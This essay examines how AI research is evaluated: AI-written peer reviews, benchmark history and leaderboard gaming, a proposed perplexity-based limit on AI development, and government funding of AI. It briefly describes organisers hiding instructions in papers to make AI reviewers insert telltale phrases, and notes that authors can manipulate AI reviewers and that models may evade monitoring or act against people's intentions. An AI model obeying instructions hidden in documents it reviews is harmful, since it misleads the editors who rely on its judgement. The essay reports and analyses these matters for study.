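If AI tools halve the effort that acceptance-oriented research takes, from 1 to 0.5, the threshold drops to an eighth of reviews. If they reduce it to zero, researchers do equally well with either kind of research when every reviewer is careful, and better with acceptance-oriented research as soon as any are not. If the tools also reduced the effort of exploratory research by the same amount, the threshold would stay at its original value. In this model, whether AI tools are bad for discovery therefore depends on which kind of research they make easier.

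For reviewers, the gain from switching to proxies is

D_R(x) = γ + κx,

where x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research. Proxies save time, and the saving matters more when reviewers have more to read. Careful reviewers have the satisfaction, and perhaps the credit, of getting it right. If acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers, or papers that are harder to check, κ is positive and proxy assessment becomes more attractive as their number grows. This in turn makes acceptance-oriented research more rewarding.

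The community can settle into either of two stable states if β and κ are positive and

α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ.

In other words, authors must gain more from exploring than from aiming for acceptance when all reviewers are careful, and less when none are. Reviewers must likewise gain more from reading carefully than from not doing so when all authors explore, and less when none do. Which state the community ends up in depends on where it starts and how quickly each side adjusts. In the state where everyone aims for acceptance, a lone author who starts exploring tends to get rejected, and a lone reviewer who starts reading carefully just loses time, so nobody has a reason to change first. Papers continue to appear and careers advance, even if the research is worth less.

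Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and nobody knows how close a real conference is to the threshold. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed 230 sources on AI in research and reviewing. They found good evidence that AI speeds up the production of papers, that reviewers use it, that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, and that conferences respond with new rules. The full loop is plausible link by link but still a hypothesis, because they found much less evidence on how authors react to those rules.

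### AI-written papers and reviews

Many reviewers do seem to be saving time by using AI. The detection company Pangram Labs classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*. Pangram classed only 1% of the papers as fully AI-generated, but estimated that AI produced more than half of the text in 9%. Detectors make mistakes, and ICLR used two of them only to alert area chairs to suspicious reviews. It also rejected papers with invented references, after at least three people had checked each case.

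Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* describes how ICML 2026 caught reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. Organisers hid instructions in the papers that made an AI model insert telltale phrases into its review. They rejected about 2% of submissions because the authors had broken the rule as reviewers. Some authors are also careless with their own papers. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contained blanks for missing results or described their own results as placeholders. He points out that this does not prove that the authors used AI or meant to deceive anyone.

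Liu and colleagues' loop works only if proxy assessment favours acceptance-oriented papers, and they cite some evidence that AI reviewers favour them. In one experiment, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that reported made-up experiments. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human panels were more likely to choose proposals that people rated as novel, but the AI model GPT-4o was not.

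A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 gave less cause for concern. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how the organisers assigned reviewers who would accept either of two AI policies, placing 1,008 under a conservative policy and 912 under a permissive one. Voss reports that average scores differed by only 0.002 points. AI may change judgments very little, or many reviewers may have ignored the policy. AI could also have raised the scores of conventional papers and lowered those of unusual ones, leaving the average unchanged but giving authors less reason to explore.

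### Limits, credits and AI reviewers

Conferences have mostly responded to the growth by limiting submissions. ICLR allows each author 20 papers for 2027, but says fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. A limit this high makes no difference to someone choosing between one paper and three. With a limit of two, the student could expect 1.02 acceptances from decent quick papers, still more than from the slow study, but only 0.52 from mediocre ones. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of reviewing time, but about 6% of the best papers were never reviewed.

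Strict limits may also change author lists more than they change research. *Want Better ML Reviews?* reports that the most prolific author at ICLR 2025 was on 42 submissions, while nobody was first author on more than seven. Senior researchers could comply with a strict limit by taking their names off some papers. In October 2026, arXiv, the main website for AI preprints, began limiting each person to two submissions a month because its volunteer moderators could not keep up with the 40,363 submissions in September. Avasthi (2026) raises the more basic objection that volunteers' spare time now determines how much research people can share, even if AI helps them do good work faster.

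Limiting each author to five papers would do little if submissions are growing because many people each submit one or two. *Want Better ML Reviews?* argues that the excess submissions are spread across the whole field, because authors lose almost nothing by submitting unfinished work. ICLR's chairs also say that AI now lets people produce papers whose main claims they can't understand or check. A conference could ask for a video of an author explaining the work. This would add effort to every paper, however many people submit, and would embarrass an author who didn't understand the work.

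Review credits are meant to improve reviews. *Want Better ML Reviews?* suggests one point for a normal review and two for an emergency one, with a three-point bonus if the review is outstanding. Researchers could spend five points to skip a review, or 50 to get an extra expert opinion on a borderline paper. In Liu and colleagues' model, a reward for completing any review doesn't change how carefully people read, because careful and careless reviewers both earn it. Only the bonus for outstanding reviews would help, and somebody would have to judge which reviews deserve it.

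For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside the human ones. Producing them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors, though people who chose to answer may have been unusually interested in AI. About half of the committee members who responded thought the AI had missed something a human would have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Respondents also complained that it had trouble telling which faults were important.

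AI reviewers may therefore be most useful for checking whether a paper is correct, which would leave human reviewers more time to judge its importance. But authors can run similar tools before submitting and revise until the objections stop, whether or not the research improves. In 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, itself offered authors an AI check of their mathematics before submission, and the committee never saw the results.

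Arbuzov and colleagues propose instead to change how conferences select papers. Twenty people who submitted other papers would rank a short summary of each paper, and only the top 30% would get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes a little over half the reviewing time and raises the slow study's chance of acceptance from 74% to 95.5%, assuming that people judge summaries about as well as papers. Three mediocre papers would then average only 0.54 acceptances, but three decent ones would average 2.06, so the student would still do better to write those if her future employer counts papers. Better reviewing cannot change that incentive, but employers could if they followed the CRA's advice to judge candidates on their best one or two publications.

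### The case for noisy reviewing

More consistent reviewing could also make it harder to publish unusual ideas. If every conference followed the majority view, none would take a paper that only one committee in five would accept. Currently, its authors can submit it to AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in turn, and if the committees judge independently, it has a 59% chance of being accepted by at least one. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their system might favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute.

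They also simulated reviewers who were swayed by polished presentation. A second set of these reviewers accepted 56% of the same papers, up from 50%. Judged by that consistency alone, reviewing would have seemed to improve, but the acceptance rate for papers in the top 3–10% fell from 75% to 66%.

Luck helps bad papers too. A paper with a 5% chance of acceptance at each conference has a 19% chance of getting into at least one of four. Each submission takes more of the reviewers' time, and the authors must be able to wait, which is difficult for a student whose funding is about to run out.

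Resubmitting a paper also helps only if reviewers disagree for independent reasons. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. If most reviewers share a dislike of novelty, the next committee will probably reject the paper too. Widespread use of AI in reviewing could have a similar effect. If all four committees relied on the same model and its output was the same each time, the unusual paper's chance of acceptance would fall from 59% to 20%, its chance at the first conference alone.

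## How benchmarks turned progress into a single number

A record score on a benchmark, which researchers call the state of the art, is the easiest sign of merit for a hurried reviewer to check. Even when a paper is hard to follow, anyone can see from its results table that the new method scored, say, 91.2% and the previous best 90.8%. AI researchers worked without such records for about thirty years, then adopted them largely because a funder wanted to know what it was paying for.

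Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct this history from archives and 45 interviews, and distinguish organic from formal evaluation. Under organic evaluation, a few reviewers decide whether to publish a claim, and the rest of the field then judges its worth by using or ignoring it. Researchers weigh accuracy against simplicity, cost, novelty and fit with theory differently, and may take years to agree. Formal evaluation requires a central authority to set a standard test with one main score. The test gives a quick result that everyone can understand, but whoever designs it decides in advance what counts as progress. Most sciences use both. Microbiologists can argue for years about how a bacterium behaves, but a treatment based on their work has to pass a clinical trial.

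### A contest for speech recognition

In early AI, organic evaluation mostly failed to produce agreement because the leading researchers wanted different things from a theory. John McCarthy thought intelligence rested on logic, Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many simple parts interacting, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to reproduce how people think. They demonstrated their ideas on small puzzles, such as stacking virtual blocks. Success on a puzzle was weak evidence about larger problems, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially, so no school could show that another was wrong. McCarthy said, "We tend to have these separate empires". For decades, DARPA, the US military's research agency and the field's main funder, had given these researchers large grants with few conditions.

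In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, compared the appeal of speech recognition research to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor", he wrote. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely ended interest in funding computational work on language until 1986, apart from one more attempt in the early 1970s.

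In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to fund speech recognition that would answer Pierce. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech, and DARPA would test them on recordings the teams had never seen. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods with the others. The scheme became known as the Common Task Framework, though people who disliked it called the contests "bake-offs". One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but money was scarce, so people took part.

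Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly the sounds a speaker is making. It estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given signal. To everyone's surprise, the statistical model won by a small margin. Wayne invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively.

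The result supports the explanation from merit. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry. Any two committees of those linguists would probably have agreed to reject the method, but a test on new recordings showed how well it worked. The earlier rejection may have been reasonable, though, because computers had been too slow and recordings too few to train the models well, even though they had existed since the 1960s.

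The score was crude because it counted every word equally. A program lost as much for getting "the" wrong as for getting "not" wrong, even though an error on "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Yet researchers used the score to settle a dispute that years of argument had not resolved, and they didn't first have to agree on what intelligence is. Contests soon spread to computer vision and document search. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a dataset for testing programs on handwritten digits, which anyone could use without entering a government contest.

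### What the score left out

Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final scores have largely replaced these plots. The invented figures below show what a reader loses.

| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 90% |
| 10 million | 92% | 95% |

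A hospital with a thousand labelled scans should choose method A. But if the benchmark supplies ten million examples, the published table contains only the last row, where method B holds the record. Similarly, the student's idea of ordering the training text might let a model reach the same score with a third less computing, but a table of final scores would show a tie.

Theory also used to count for more. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework for calculating how much data and computation a program needs to learn a rule that is probably about right. Vladimir Vapnik, a Soviet mathematician, analysed how a model's ability to handle new cases depends on its simplicity. Other researchers valued decision trees because a person can read each step that leads to an answer. A method that did well by any of these standards could attract interest even if another method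 was slightly more accurate.

Benchmarks alone did not end this variety. Several families of methods came in and out of fashion during the 1990s and 2000s. Journals still asked for theory, and with the data and computers of the time, no family was far ahead on accuracy. This changed after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with an error rate over ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Research on rival methods then lost ground. AlexNet's design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000, and it trained on graphics cards. A reviewer looking for theoretical novelty could reasonably have rejected it. The contest showed that making an old design much bigger worked, which few of the field's other standards would have revealed.

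*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a revised version of Koch and Peterson's paper, argues that benchmarks and large neural networks then reinforced each other. Large networks are good at raising accuracy, so a field that rewards accuracy favours them. They are also hard to interpret, so reviewers struggle to judge them by anything except accuracy. The argument is plausible, but cheaper data and computing would have made large networks more attractive under almost any system of evaluation, and the two causes are hard to separate in the historical record.

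### From a score to a target

In Sears's contest, competitors could not see the test recordings in advance, and the agency that paid for the work also ran the test. Public benchmarks usually have neither safeguard. Researchers download the test data, score their own systems and choose which results to publish.

Koch and Peterson found that a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to be accepted at major conferences, although a record alone was not enough. The safest way to set a record is to change the current best system slightly. A new approach usually starts well below the record. If it reaches 85% when the record is 95%, its developers may need years of work before they have a result that is easy to state and reward. Neural networks were in this position in the early 2000s, when they were slow and awkward to train, and a student who chose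 a topic by its benchmark scores would have worked on something else.

Trying many small changes also gives chance more opportunities to produce a record. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and on the scale normally used for this, a model whose rating is d points higher than its opponent's should win a share

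P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes. The site let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which by the formula turns an even match into one that the chosen model wins 64% of the time.

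Private testing can legitimately help a company learn which version people prefer before it releases one. If the versions differ, the top scorer is probably better at pleasing voters and deserves part of its lead. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the site in which submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. That advantage is luck, and a competitor with only one attempt loses places to it although its model is no worse. Publishing every private score would at least show readers how many versions a company tested to get its top score, and collecting fresh votes on the chosen version would remove the part of its lead that came from luck.

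Test questions can also end up in the training data without anyone cheating. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where the questions from public benchmarks are easy to find, often with answers. Suppose one model would get 80% on new questions and another would get 78%, but the second was trained on some of the test questions and gains five points. The weaker model then leads by 83% to 80%. The scores have also become important outside research laboratories. Chief executives quote their models' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders.

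### Why rankings held up

Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher who studies benchmarks, accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. He argues that the rankings kept some value even though researchers put the test data online and reused them for years. Statisticians had always advised keeping test data locked away, because people who see their scores and adjust their methods will gradually fit the test. According to the textbooks, this reuse should have made the results worthless.

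CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, and each may rest on hundreds of unpublished trials. Yet it ranks well-known models in largely the same order as ImageNet, which has far more detailed pictures. ImageNet's rankings also agree well with those on many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. But the models' accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

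Part of the reason is that a large test leaves limited room for luck. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the score of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. If 15,000 equally good models took the test and their luck were independent, the best score would be only about 1.2 points too high. This calculation understates the role of luck in real research, where people keep the changes that happened to help and build on them, so luck can accumulate. It still shows why a 30-question test is much easier to top by accident.

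Comparing two models also removes errors that they share. Write a model's score as

s = q − d + o,

where q is its quality, d is the difficulty of the test and o is what it has gained from being fitted to that particular test. The gap between models 1 and 2 is then

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (o₁ − o₂).

When two models take the same test, its difficulty doesn't affect the gap between their scores. Fitting the models to the test doesn't affect the gap either, if both teams have gained equally from it. Suppose two models score 95% and 92% on an old test, and each owes four points to fitting. On a new test that is six points harder, they would lose ten points each and score 85% and 82%. Anyone who expected 95% on the new test would be badly misled, but the better model would still be ahead.

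By the same reasoning, a ranking fails when some entries gain more from fitting to the test than others. The gains are likely to be similar in a contest where each team tunes its own entry, but they differ when researchers tune their new method more carefully than the baseline, as happened with the neural recommender systems. Claims that a model has overtaken people are also risky, because only the model has been fitted to the test.

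Equal preparation is harder to achieve with language models, because outsiders don't know what each company's model was trained on. Hardt suggests giving every model the same extra training on material for the task before testing it, so that all of them are prepared. Another difficulty is combining a language model's results across many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third, which drops A to fourth on that task. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

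In some areas, researchers have never agreed on how to rank methods. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) points out that people who use reinforcement learning still rely on variants of PPO, a training method from around 2016, though he believes better methods exist. He argues that nobody cares about the standard tests, such as Atari games, for their own sake. Researchers want a method that will work on some later problem, and they have no accepted way to judge that from scores on many small tests. PPO may also have lasted because it works well enough, but if Vinitsky is right, researchers can have plenty of benchmarks and still be unable to tell which of their ideas are best. Hardt's evidence comes mainly from image classification, where the new datasets posed much the same task as the old ones. It also concerns accuracy, so it does not answer the complaint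 that explanation and data efficiency stopped counting.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a single number to decide when AI development should stop for a while. The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

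L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity in natural logarithms. At a log-perplexity of 0.69, perplexity is 2, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

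Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he published the company's figures even though competitors would see where it stood. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same OpenAI code, which was kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed shared safety standards in which developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

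On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence, or AI much more capable than people, can surpass them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman see perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" and want developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They also argue that the rules must be shared, or cautious companies will fall behind.

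Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published his company's curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining, above all through reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress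 in that time came from later stages of training.

How much a limit would still slow progress depends on how much those later stages of training can improve models on their own. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into later training.

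Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily game the measure. Companies usually want their benchmark scores to look better, but one close to a perplexity limit would want its score to look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to every Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite. A company could also use a less obvious method. Suppose one token in a hundred is of some unimportant kind, and the company trains its model to give each of these a probability about 22,000 times smaller than before. That adds 10 to the surprise at each such token and 0.1 to the average, enough to hide almost eight months of improvement at OpenAI's recent pace.

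Companies can get different scores without gaming anything. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56. Anthropic's models would therefore reach a limit that ignored this difference earlier, which gives the company an interest in the outcome, whatever the merits of Kaplan's case. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test set.

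The remaining objection concerns the research the limit would encourage. If the limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. They would then have a stock of unused methods when the limit was lifted or somebody broke it.

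Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Each of these is harder to measure than perplexity, and the results are easier to dispute. Larsen and colleagues share most of his worries but would still welcome the limit. They think a delay is worth something even if progress is faster afterwards, and that competent auditors would probably notice the worst gaming, after which the rule could be improved. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party to judge the results. DARPA did this in the speech contests, but Constantin says that Altman and Brockman do not specify who would do it for perplexity, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

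## How government funders choose and drop research directions

DARPA used scores to choose which team to fund in its speech contests. For much of the previous twenty years, its officials had funded researchers they trusted and let them pick their own problems. Governments more often fund projects, which panels of researchers score from written proposals. An agency can also hire a programme manager who plans what a field should build, then pays groups to build it.

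Who gets blamed when research fails depends on how it was chosen. Suppose an agency pays a student to study ordered training text and nothing comes of it. If an official chose her because he believed in her, he looks like a poor judge of people. Next time he may prefer a famous professor's protégé, since nobody will hold that choice against him. If a panel chose her project, each member only gave a score, and the officials can show that they funded proposals in order of merit. Most of the blame falls on the student. The next panel will see that she did not deliver what she promised, so she learns to propose experiments she is fairly sure will work. If her study was part of a manager's plan, he has to explain the failure to his director or to Congress. He will avoid goals that sound useless to them, and he may be slow to admit that a goal is out of reach. Hardly anyone is blamed for turning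 down a good idea, because few people find out.

### ARPA's trust in a few laboratories

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500 towards the 1956 summer workshop that launched AI as a field. In 1963, ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) gave MIT a $2.2 million grant for computing research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI made up roughly a third of the MIT project, with few specific objectives, and the agency provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s.

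J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran ARPA's computing office, believed in funding "people, not projects", according to Koch and Peterson. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes an office with a director, a few managers and one or two secretaries, which often answered proposals within weeks or even days. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and a few other universities received most of the funding. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that researchers told ARPA their plans only in general terms. Once the money arrived, he said, "we did what we thought was right with it".

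The officials relied on reputation and personal acquaintance. Licklider worked on the MIT proposal with a former colleague there, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher who did well under the system, said that people outside it saw an "in" group made up of students of Newell, Simon, Minsky and a few others. In the early 1970s, he and twenty or thirty other grantees would meet for a few days to help ARPA plan its next year or two of projects.

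Critics object that funding a few laboratories with similar views could leave other ideas without money, and that ARPA recruited its managers from the same circle. Roland and Shiman report that even computer scientists outside the circle tended to think the results justified the money. ARPA's support produced benefits fairly quickly in time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and in graphics and networks. AI took longer, but it had useful by-products. LISP, a programming language that McCarthy designed for AI, needed automatic memory management, and the National Research Council traces its influence through to later languages such as Java. A panel scoring a proposal on machine reasoning could hardly have foreseen that influence. Nobody knows what other laboratories would have done with the same money, although computers were so expensive that ARPA could not have equipped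 many laboratories.

The system depended on nobody above ARPA asking what the money had achieved, but Congress began to ask during the Vietnam War. A provision in a 1970 law barred the Defense Department from doing basic research. Congress repealed it the next year, but the department kept its stricter policies. At first these policies changed the paperwork more than the research. Feigenbaum recalled that ARPA officials found the researchers' military justifications so silly that they wrote their own and attached them to the proposals without showing the researchers.

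George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, changed the research it funded. He required managers to answer six questions before he would approve their programmes, including what was new about the idea and how anyone would know it was making progress. By his account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people and ask no questions, which he called irresponsible. Basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's budget at the start of the decade to about 40%.

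Heilmeier also cut speech recognition research when it missed its targets. He had better evidence than Licklider had asked for, but the missed targets showed only that the work was behind schedule, not whether more time would help. He may have stopped too soon. By 1979 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT had concluded that the sounds of speech were far easier to analyse than people had believed, and the field made especially good progress in the 1980s.

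### Two reports that cut whole fields

Officials who drop a field can protect themselves with an expert report. By 1963 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, and experts disagreed strongly about its promise. The agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee was led by John Pierce, who attacked speech recognition research three years after it reported.

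ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepts two grounds for an agency to fund research. The work could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or better performance. The committee concluded that most of the funding for machine translation had been given for practical reasons, and it judged the work by its practical results.

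*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reports that the committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. A chapter of the committee's report, *The Crucial Problems of Translation*, opens with the sentence "There is no emergency in the field of translation." The Air Force took 109 days to translate documents by machine and have people correct the output, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee's experiment suggested that people needed about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a good human translation. An agency pays for a translation once, but every additional reader of a bad one loses time. The committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

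The decision to drop this research direction rested on unusually many measurements, but the committee did not use them all fairly. It compared the output of four systems on ordinary scientific text with twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older translations were more readable. The 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, and two of the four newer systems were still prototypes. The committee also put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million. Hutchins thinks only $12–13 million of that may have gone to American research on translation. The committee considered only the government's need to read Russian, leaving out other languages and business users.

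The committee wanted research on computers and language to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, enough for four or five centres. An Academy official wrote in a covering letter that colleagues had asked for this statement because they feared that the report, read by itself, might end support for the whole subject. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, announced a victory for "plain untransistorized man".

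According to Hutchins, the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and convinced other scientists that it was hopeless. Some projects had lost their money earlier, and two university groups carried on into the 1970s. Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. But the committee's evidence concerned the cost of translating Russian in the mid-1960s, and was a poor guide to what better methods might do in ten years. The reaction was perhaps stronger than the evidence justified because officials could stop paying for machine translation without giving a reason, but if they continued after 1966 they would have had to explain why they had ignored the Academy.

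Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. His report appeared in 1973. He thought that automation and the use of computers to study the brain were worthwhile, but that the work meant to connect them, especially on robots, had been disappointing. One of his main arguments was that programs would fail on realistic problems because the number of possibilities would grow exponentially. The council then cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities.

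Lighthill relied on his own reading of the field and ran no experiment like ALPAC's. His argument about exponential growth was sound for the methods of the time, but it did not rule out other methods. He was also judging the prospects of an entire field, which is much harder than calculating the cost of a translated page.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced a ten-year programme to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Roland and Shiman judge that the United States was then ahead of Japan in almost every important part of computing. But Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in cars and consumer electronics and were threatening to do the same in memory chips, so the announcement was still alarming.

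Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted a bigger budget. He believed that chips, computers with many processors, and AI were all close to major advances. The Japanese programme gave him another argument. Congress wanted to see practical benefits, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name some. Kahn thought it rather futile to promise particular applications of uncertain research, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. DARPA chose the three applications named in that title. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) describes the resulting programme as a plan for "machine intelligence technology" that would solve critical problems in defence. The programme cost about $1 billion.

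A central part of the plan was expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from specialists' knowledge. DARPA wanted a general-purpose version that could hold 30,000 rules and that any user could fill with knowledge of a new subject. It hired two start-ups: Teknowledge, which had no product yet, and IntelliCorp, whose product fell far short of the goal. Roland and Shiman say these were the best proposals DARPA received.

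Allen Sears managed both contracts and also proposed the speech recognition contests. In speech he could count the words each program got wrong. For expert systems he had no such test and depended mostly on meetings, about twice a year, with researchers who kept a code of silence about each other's failings. Roland and Shiman write that a manager in this position took his clues from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", and from whether a speaker was confident enough to hold the audience. That confidence may well have come from good results, but it may also have come from skill at speaking.

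In October 1986 Sears asked for $5.4 million to continue Teknowledge's work for two years. The following September Jack Schwartz took over the computing office. He had argued that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for narrow tasks, and that AI researchers had yet to find any general principles. He gave each researcher fifteen minutes or less to justify the funding, and told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no more money after their current contracts ended. Teknowledge's system was late and deficient, and IntelliCorp's researchers built separate parts that did not work together. Roland and Shiman conclude that nobody could have built the general-purpose system with what people knew at the time.

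Schwartz appears to have been right to stop the work, and a panel might have taken longer to do it. But within a year, two managers had made opposite decisions about the same projects. The commercial market for AI had begun to collapse in the meantime, which provided some new evidence, but otherwise the main change was the person in charge. A plan also reflects what its author notices. Kahn gave little attention to the personal computer, and competition in that market eventually funded far more research than Strategic Computing did.

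DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then cancelled the contract. The head of its computing office reasoned that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland finished the book without DARPA's money. Japan's programme ended in the early 1990s without producing the promised intelligent machines.

### Canada's small neural-network programme

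In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by governments and private donors, started a programme on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. A small group of researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, met regularly through the programme. Most of the field had lost interest in neural networks and the group had no benchmark results to support its approach, so CIFAR was betting on Hinton and the people he chose. Eight years later, Hinton and two of his students entered their neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest.

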